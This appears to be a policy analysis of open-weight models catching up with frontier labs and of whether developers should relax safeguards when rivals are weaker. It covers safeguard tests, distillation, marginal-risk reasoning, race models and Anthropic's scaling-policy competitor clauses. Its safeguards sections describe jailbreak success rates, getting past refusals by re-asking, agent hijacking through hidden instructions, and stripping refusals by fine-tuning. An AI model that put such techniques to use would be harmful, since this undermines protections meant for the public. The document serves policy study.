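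The evidence for biology is much thinner, and any estimate of the gap in months would be little better than a guess. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 also scored close to Opus 4.8 on CAISI's science tests. It got 91.4% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8, and was about five points behind on harder science problems. But these are written tests, and the laboratory trial with novices suggested that such tests are a poor guide to what someone can do in a lab.

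### Safeguards in the same tests

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is the most useful comparison of safeguards because CAISI sent the same requests to several companies' models. It sent 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them in both rounds, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten exploit-building tasks with no stated bad intent, each up to 300 messages long. GLM-5.2 never refused, which suggests it would rarely refuse an attacker who left out the motive.

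In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It tested the American models with the classifiers that ordinary customers face, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added safeguards, so Z.ai's own service may block more questions. CAISI's choice is still sensible for studying misuse, since an attacker would probably avoid Z.ai's servers too.

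SaferAI's result was starker. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. The wording of the requests may explain some of the difference from CAISI's result, because CAISI's cyber questions were obviously malicious. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, usually one that involved working out how a finished program operates, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint test.

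The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also held back the weights for two weeks because of the cyber risk. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them that Chinese practices for managing open-weight risk were "becoming more sophisticated". But Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic picked the techniques and knows its own defences well, so the comparison may overstate Claude's advantage. Some gap is still unsurprising, because Anthropic relies on classifiers and Z.ai gives away the weights.

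Chinese developers also differ from one another, and a model with one weakness doesn't necessarily have others. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document for an AI assistant to carry out. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Under attacks tailored to each model, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. A company that wants a safe office assistant and a government that worries about hackers could fairly rank the same model differently.

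This evidence does not show where xAI or Meta rank. CAISI compared the Chinese models with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and the joint tests of Kimi K3 focused more on capability than on refusals.

### Why safeguards on open weights do not bind

Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the developer's classifiers and monitoring, so only the model's trained refusals remain. Users can remove those too, by fine-tuning the model or directly editing the weights responsible for them. AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights. CAISI's testers only wrote prompts, without changing the weights, so CAISI treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is.

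Z.ai can improve the next GLM, but copies of GLM-5.3 will stay as they are, on computers it doesn't know about. Large models need expensive hardware, which keeps some amateurs from running them at home, but attackers can rent the hardware or pay other companies that host open models.

Developers can make open-weight models safer by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text relevant to biological weapons and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than models with safeguards added afterwards, and lost no unrelated ability that the researchers could measure. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a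 search tool, and they were far smaller than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Filtering looks more promising for biology than for hacking, because finding software flaws draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, which coding models need.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers (sometimes with the reasoning), and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the work of discovering good answers, though the developer still has to build and train a capable model first. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

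On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

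Neither side's claim is easy to check from outside. If rivals catch up mainly through distillation, a restricted release should help protect a developer's lead, since rivals can't easily copy answers they can't buy. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, two months after Mythos-class models became generally available, so it might have learned from them or might have relied on its own methods. Distillation is a poor explanation for any skill in which an open model beats the model it supposedly copied.

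### The case for open release

AISI warns that the misuse risk from open weights is irreversible, but it also explains why people want them. Users can run the model privately, without sending data to the developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and build on it knowing that no company can change or withdraw it. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including some done by AISI's own staff. Solaiman worries that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies, and this concern matters more now that governments and firms build so much on these models.

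Cost is a large part of the appeal. AISI estimates that one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28. The lower price is much easier to afford, both for a small company that wants to check its software every night and for a criminal.

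The strongest argument for open release in cyber security is that it gives defenders access. Z.ai makes this argument directly, and Baptista and Chen report that the company presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access like that of Mythos. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's restricted programme found more than 10,000, so a closed release can also help defenders on a large scale, but only those the developer selects. Fasano and colleagues concede that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects such open models to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Axios also reports that researchers at the firm Dream found that an automated attack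 on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees objected specifically to Chinese open models (summarised in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). They found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. The chairmen call this a security risk that would take years to undo, and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But they also want the United States to build up its own open models, so they are worried mainly about dependence on China. An American open model would leave a developer's misuse problem unchanged.

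### How long a restriction lasts

The best estimates suggest that restricting a hacking capability keeps it out of openly downloadable models for about four to seven months. Mythos fits that range, though the result depends on the starting date. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, six months after Anthropic had Mythos-class models, nearly five months after it announced Mythos Preview, and less than three months after it let the public use Mythos-class models.

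Rivals with closed models can catch up much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With safeguards off, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on CAISI's set of hacking puzzles, ahead of Mythos Preview's 65.6%, though it was well behind on ExploitBench. Anthropic was the only developer with some of these skills for weeks at most, but attackers had to wait months to get them without working safeguards.

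The range comes from a handful of models, and a single release can change it, so it is not a forecast. The gap could widen if distillation becomes harder or if Chinese companies start keeping their best weights private, as Meta has with Muse Spark. It could shrink if a developer that releases its weights finds a better training method first. A developer planning a restricted release in cyber could reasonably expect a lead of about six months while preparing for only three. In biology, no measurement is good enough to support even a rough estimate like this.

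## Should a developer relax its safeguards when rivals have few?

Strict safeguards turn away some legitimate customers. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's model, the developer may be losing those customers for little benefit. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models, which could allow them to lower their safeguards if a rival had weaker ones.

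The argument for relaxing safeguards rests on four claims. Society bears the total risk from all AI models, whoever made them. A rival's unguarded model already creates the danger. One developer's safeguards therefore reduce the total risk very little, because attackers will use the rival's model instead. Restraint also takes time and money, so the developer falls behind and loses its influence over the industry and its ability to do safety research on the best models.

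The most detailed argument of this kind from inside a developer is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's implied commitment to pause if it could not keep risks low. He believes that some companies close behind the frontier would see one developer's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". But his argument is about pausing unilaterally, a much bigger sacrifice than running a misuse classifier, so it does not by itself justify switching a classifier off. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company still promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did.

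### A worked example

In this invented example, rivals' models create a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. A developer has a similar model, and releasing it would add 0.05 percentage points to that risk with safeguards or 0.5 points without. The increases are small because most people who would misuse the new model could already use a rival's. If the new model were the only one in the world, the yearly risk would be 0.2% with safeguards and 2% without.

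The developer can drop the safeguards under a marginal standard that allows 0.5 points of added risk, but it has to keep them under an absolute standard that allows 0.5%, because without them its model alone would create a 2% risk. Suppose that five developers face this choice one after another and each release adds the same amount of risk.

| Developer | Marginal standard | Absolute standard | Total risk if all drop safeguards | Total risk if all keep them |
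|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | May drop safeguards | Must keep them | 2.5% | 2.05% |
| Second | May drop safeguards | Must keep them | 3.0% | 2.10% |
| Third | May drop safeguards | Must keep them | 3.5% | 2.15% |
| Fourth | May drop safeguards | Must keep them | 4.0% | 2.20% |
| Fifth | May drop safeguards | Must keep them | 4.5% | 2.25% |

Each developer can truthfully say that relaxing its safeguards added only half a percentage point, but together the five raised the total risk from 2% to 4.5%. The problem gets worse if developers measure their contribution as a share of the existing risk. Half a point is 25% of the 2% that the first developer faces but only 12.5% of the 4% that the fifth faces, so later developers find it easier to call their contribution small.

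Half a percentage point may not be a small increase in risk anyway. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, each developer that drops its safeguards adds 4,500 expected deaths a year, and those deaths matter just as much when rivals already pose a 2% risk.

The absolute standard also has a weakness, since a developer can follow it at great expense without reducing the rivals' 2%. A cap on the total would address this more directly. A 3% cap would let the first two developers drop their safeguards, but not the third. But every developer would want to be among the first two, so the cap would need an enforcer with authority over all of them.

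Williams and colleagues call this build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warned that layering small marginal risks could eventually lead a company to release an unacceptably dangerous technology without meaning to. A developer can also pass a marginal test by taking smaller steps, according to the forum post *marginal risk is bs*. In its example, a single release that added 0.5 points of risk would exceed a limit of 0.1 points, but ten releases that each added 0.05 points would all pass.

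The answer depends largely on what the developer compares its model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available and so rises whenever a more dangerous model is released. OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds use the fixed baseline, but a company can still consider rivals' models later, when it decides which safeguards to require.

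Comparing a model's risks with those already present still has a legitimate use, because it keeps precautions in proportion to the danger the model adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But it finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with those alternatives.

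### Is the rival's model a real substitute?

To use the marginal argument, a developer has to know that a rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Companies find it hard to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. To judge a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on published scores, which can be incomplete or exaggerated, and it cannot see all of the rival's safeguards. CAISI and SaferAI got very different refusal results for GLM-5.2, so a developer could have cited whichever suited it.

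*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a comparison OpenAI made before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. Two open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. Similar scores on one test did not show that the release would add no risk.

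Attackers may not use a rival's model even if it is equally capable. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know which model is most dangerous, so they may try a famous one. They may also already use the careful developer's model and find it hard to switch, especially to an open-weight model that they have to run themselves. Two models can also be more useful together than either is alone, since one might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code.

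The risk a second source adds also depends on how much danger the first creates. A reader of *marginal risk is bs* considered an extreme case in which each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and each system has a 90% chance of being deadly. One developer alone creates a 72% risk, a second raises it to 86.4% and a third to 89.3%. The third adds less than three points because disaster was already so likely. This supports the marginal argument, but only when the existing risk is enormous. When independent projects each carry a small risk, the total is close to the sum, so two 1% risks combine to 1.99%.

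Accidental harm depends more on how many people use a model than deliberate attacks do. A terrorist may need only one unguarded model, but a chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms more people as more people use it. A rival's dangerous chatbot therefore gives a developer very little reason to relax its own safeguards against bad advice.

The answer also depends on whether the rival publishes its model's weights or hosts the model itself. The danger from published weights is permanent, but a rival that hosts its model can strengthen its safeguards later. A developer that had relaxed its own safeguards in response would then have the model that is easier to misuse. The rival could also cite that relaxation as a reason not to improve.

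### What does restraint cost?

Karnofsky's argument about competitive disadvantage is strongest for a long pause. He thinks Anthropic could not protect its models against theft by the best-resourced governments in the next few years without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something similarly drastic. Less careful companies would use that time to catch up. He also doubts a pause would alarm anyone. Nine months after Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, it had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. Karnofsky fears people would see a pause based on such ambiguous evidence as crying wolf. Williams and Freund think instead that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and might have prompted others to act.

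Misuse safeguards are much less of a burden. They slow some requests, block some legitimate ones and take up engineers' time, but the company keeps training and selling models. Anthropic has unusually strict biological safeguards, yet Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described it in September 2026 as winning the AI race. It may have lost sales because of these safeguards and still kept its position. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and prepare a company for future regulation.

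Karnofsky also credits the old policy with much of the resistance of Anthropic's models to jailbreaks. Dozens of decisions about classifiers, customer exemptions and partner platforms had to fit together, and a public goal helped busy teams cooperate. A company that reconsidered its safeguards after each rival's release might lose some of that cooperation. Karnofsky is unsure, though, whether the result was worth the effort.

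### Who judges?

The company that would profit from releasing a model usually also estimates how much risk the release adds. Williams and colleagues warn that the company may overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors', and that competitive pressure can reinforce both errors. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking about a potential market worth $30 trillion. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that even a company founded for safety comes under pressure to maximise profit, because it needs investors' money to stay at the frontier.

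Strict rules can distort judgement too. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to pause or slow down if it had declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models had not, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had instead kept the pause commitment and used its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that the marginal risk was small. Under either standard, bias affects the estimate that determines whether the company can release a model, so an outside judge would help.

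Companies in other industries can rarely excuse a danger by pointing to competitors. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths. They do find similar reasoning in biosecurity research, where an extra laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but governments regulate those laboratories strictly. *marginal risk is bs* objects on moral grounds that if a careless laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, finding an equally careless one elsewhere does not make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable.

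The law may also reject a developer's excuse that people could have done the same harm with a rival's model. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops a fatal cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death.

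The marginal argument is strongest for a narrow group of cyber skills. Relaxing a developer's classifier for one kind of software flaw could reduce total harm if an open-weight model demonstrably matches the developer's own at finding such flaws, attackers already use that model, and the classifier is blocking many defenders. The argument is much weaker in biology because nobody has measured the gap between models well, and blocking dangerous requests inconveniences fewer people.

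### A model of a safety race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition can lead teams to cut safety even though a disaster would hurt them too. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

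Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the extra risk it now runs in that case is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or they dislike each other more. They take more when μ is large, because capability then affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

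In the model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, there is no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. With five teams, the risk is 60% if nobody knows and about 67% in both other cases. When capabilities are public, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. If e = 1, a capability lead of 0.3 over the next team gives a safety level of 0.3. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take more risks, but this raises the chance of disaster only if every team is weak.

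As an exception, public information can be safer than private information if enmity and μ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% when both teams know everything and 78% when each knows only about itself. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows anything.

Frontier developers learn a good deal about each other's abilities from benchmarks and government tests, so their situation is closest to the case where capabilities are public. A lead of only a few months is therefore a reason to worry about the leader's precautions as well as the followers'. Hiding capabilities would not be a simple solution, because secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, as Armstrong and colleagues note. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, also suggests that competitive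 position causes risk-taking.

The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in reality criminals can also misuse an AI that came second. The model also leaves out customers who prefer a safer product and assumes that every precaution slows a team down. It does explain why well-informed rivals might each cut safety, even if they would all be better off if none did.

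### The unilateralist's curse

Dangerous releases can happen even without competition. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want only the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person honestly estimates whether the action would help. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the action happens as soon as one person's estimate is favourable, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

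If each of N developers independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful release to be beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value of a release is −1, and each developer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes it is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. Real developers also profit from a release, which makes an overoptimistic estimate more likely.

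The unilateralist's curse matters most for open weights, because nobody can undo a mistaken release. It partly supports the marginal argument, since with many capable developers, one of them probably will release a dangerous model. But it also gives a developer about to release first a reason to distrust its own optimism, particularly if others with similar models have held back. Bostrom and colleagues calculate a correction for a case in which true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

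Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone share their evidence, correct for the unilateralist's curse or defer to a group decision. Microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February. A vote among frontier developers would be less convincing, because someone who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that builds it. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought an action harmful may never have acquired the ability to take it, so a vote among those who can act may favour the optimists.

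Conformity would sometimes have prevented good actions. Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. One reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that unilateral action is mostly beneficial. A developer that publishes a model everyone else restricts might likewise be the only one to help defenders the others left out. The same mathematics applies to vetoes, so if a joint pause needs everyone's agreement, the developer most pessimistic about the pause can block it.

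### The race to the top

The marginal argument takes rivals' safeguards as given, but Amodei thinks a careful developer can improve them. In the "race to the top" he describes in his November 2026 essay, rivals match a company's responsible practices to compete for recruits, and they adopt the safety methods it has published. Customers and the media sometimes put similar pressure on them, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He thinks the strategy works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading, which matters because, as he admits, leading also speeds up the field.

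If he is right, safeguards are worth more than the worked example suggested. A developer that keeps its safeguards saves 0.45 points directly, and 0.9 in total if its example leads one of the other four to keep theirs. A developer that relaxes its safeguards may likewise give others a reason to do the same.

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that safety practices spread between developers. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticizes the policy's 2026 version but credits the original with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs. Embedded evaluators may be another case. After Anthropic committed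 to them, a White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's overall strategy deeply flawed but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

Companies can copy a safety practice without adopting much of its substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 13% for risk modelling and zero for having outsiders look for unfamiliar dangers before release. Anthropic's example evidently does not influence every company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again ranked Anthropic first overall. OpenAI led in risk assessment, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral.

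Weaker practices may spread in the same way. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024. By April 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had published frameworks that in some form compared their models' risks with those of rivals' models. The timing does not prove that they copied Anthropic, and their approaches differ. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 changes as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting its new transparency measures. Mowshowitz expects that pointing to worse rivals will become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead.

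Critics mainly object to the claim that a careful company should lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better practices, and draws rivals into both. He thinks its best practices are still badly inadequate, and that it could improve the industry from second place. He also sees a flaw in the hiring mechanism, because candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and other companies then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

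Nathan Calvin, another critic, lists actions that look more like an attempt to win the race, including computing deals worth $500 billion and the comment "you can't do safety from second place". In a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei concedes that some of these actions were mistakes, but says that Anthropic's sacrifices for safety, such as its biological safeguards and its support for California's SB 53, far outweigh them. He also insists that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier.

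The evidence for Amodei's claim that practices can spread is stronger than the evidence for his claim that Anthropic must lead. Rivals can use a published method whoever wrote it, and companies could have copied the first safety framework from a firm in third place. Leading probably adds some influence over recruits and customers, but nobody has measured how much, or how much Anthropic's lead has sped up its rivals. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than the competition, but he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

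## What do the labs' own policies say about rivals?

When Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, it promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026, largely because it could not count on rivals to pause too. By then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all addressed rivals in their frameworks, each in a different way.

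### From a promise to pause to a plan

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic described the first levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in response to a reckless rival only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have consulted governments first.

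METR, which developed the idea of such policies with Holden Karnofsky, had suggested a broader exception. As Karnofsky recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a company could keep scaling if its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

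Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguard requirements if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would be adding little risk in that situation. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The new version also loosened the testing schedule from every three months to after six months of improvements or a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic also admitted that, under the first version, its latest tests had been three days late and some had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.

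In May 2025, the month it first applied its level 3 protections, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that level 3 security had to stop. It reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous biological help through a universal jailbreak than through a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one anyway. Karnofsky reports that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and he thinks stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic still summarised the policy that month as a public promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

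On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were a weak argument for action by other companies or governments. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined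 the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's intent.

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends to the whole industry. For known biological weapons, the two are nearly the same. Anthropic will keep or improve its level 3 protections and expects these to meet the recommended standard. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends more than it thinks it can promise alone. The recommended standard is that even a well-funded team of experts should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen one. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as level 3 to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting threats from novel weapons early.

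Anthropic also sets out its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find jailbreaks of its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page records that it met this goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early. This is an improvement in safeguards, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

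Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Its policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, still lists version 3.4, from July, as current.

### The three competitor scenarios

An appendix to Anthropic's current policy sets out what the company will do in three situations involving competitors. In the first, Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and release until it does. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

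In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that its competitors are careful, meaning that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed the overall protection these competitors provide, and again delay until it does. It only has to make its best effort to assess what they are doing, and the duty to match them or delay doesn't apply if even one of them lacks a strong argument.

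Under the third commitment, if Anthropic has strong evidence that one competitor's measure reduces risk significantly more than its own, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to catch up. It does not necessarily have to delay anything in the meantime. This is the only one of the three that can apply to today's ordinary models.

Anthropic considers a model highly capable once it concludes that the model has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. That can happen if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It can also happen if AI progress doubles in pace compared with both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. AI doing the research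 must plausibly be a large part of the reason for the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years of normal progress in one. For example, if a normal year multiplies both computing power and algorithmic efficiency by 3, for a combined gain of 9, a year at double the pace would multiply the total by 9 × 9 = 81.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools prevent a sharp slowdown but only keep progress steady, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration.

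On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. The company said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had published a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The filing did not identify the future models or give a date for them, so it is unclear whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, as the first scenario requires.

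The rest of that scenario's requirements look harder to meet. OpenAI was at most weeks behind Mythos Preview in some skills, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor was close. The second scenario is also unlikely if a company with safety practices as weak as xAI's is about to build a comparable model.

### When a rival is close and careless

Neither duty to delay applies if a careless rival is about to build a highly capable model, yet that is when competition puts the most pressure on a developer to cut its own precautions.

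Anthropic still plans to maintain its level 3 protections, and it must keep publishing risk reports on its models every three to six months. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if that model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

Anthropic must meet further requirements if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that rivals already create. It must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report before Anthropic can proceed. The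 trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

Karnofsky accepts that the competitor commitments are weak. He describes them as an attempt to "signal intentions" and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are small. Anthropic can't easily tell how well its competitors protect their models, or even how capable their unreleased models are. If it had promised to pause unless it could confirm that they were being careful, it might have been forced into a costly pause that nobody thought wise, just because it lacked information. But he thinks the commitments could help prevent a race to the bottom if every relevant company approached safety as Anthropic does, because each would then have reason to show the others its evidence.

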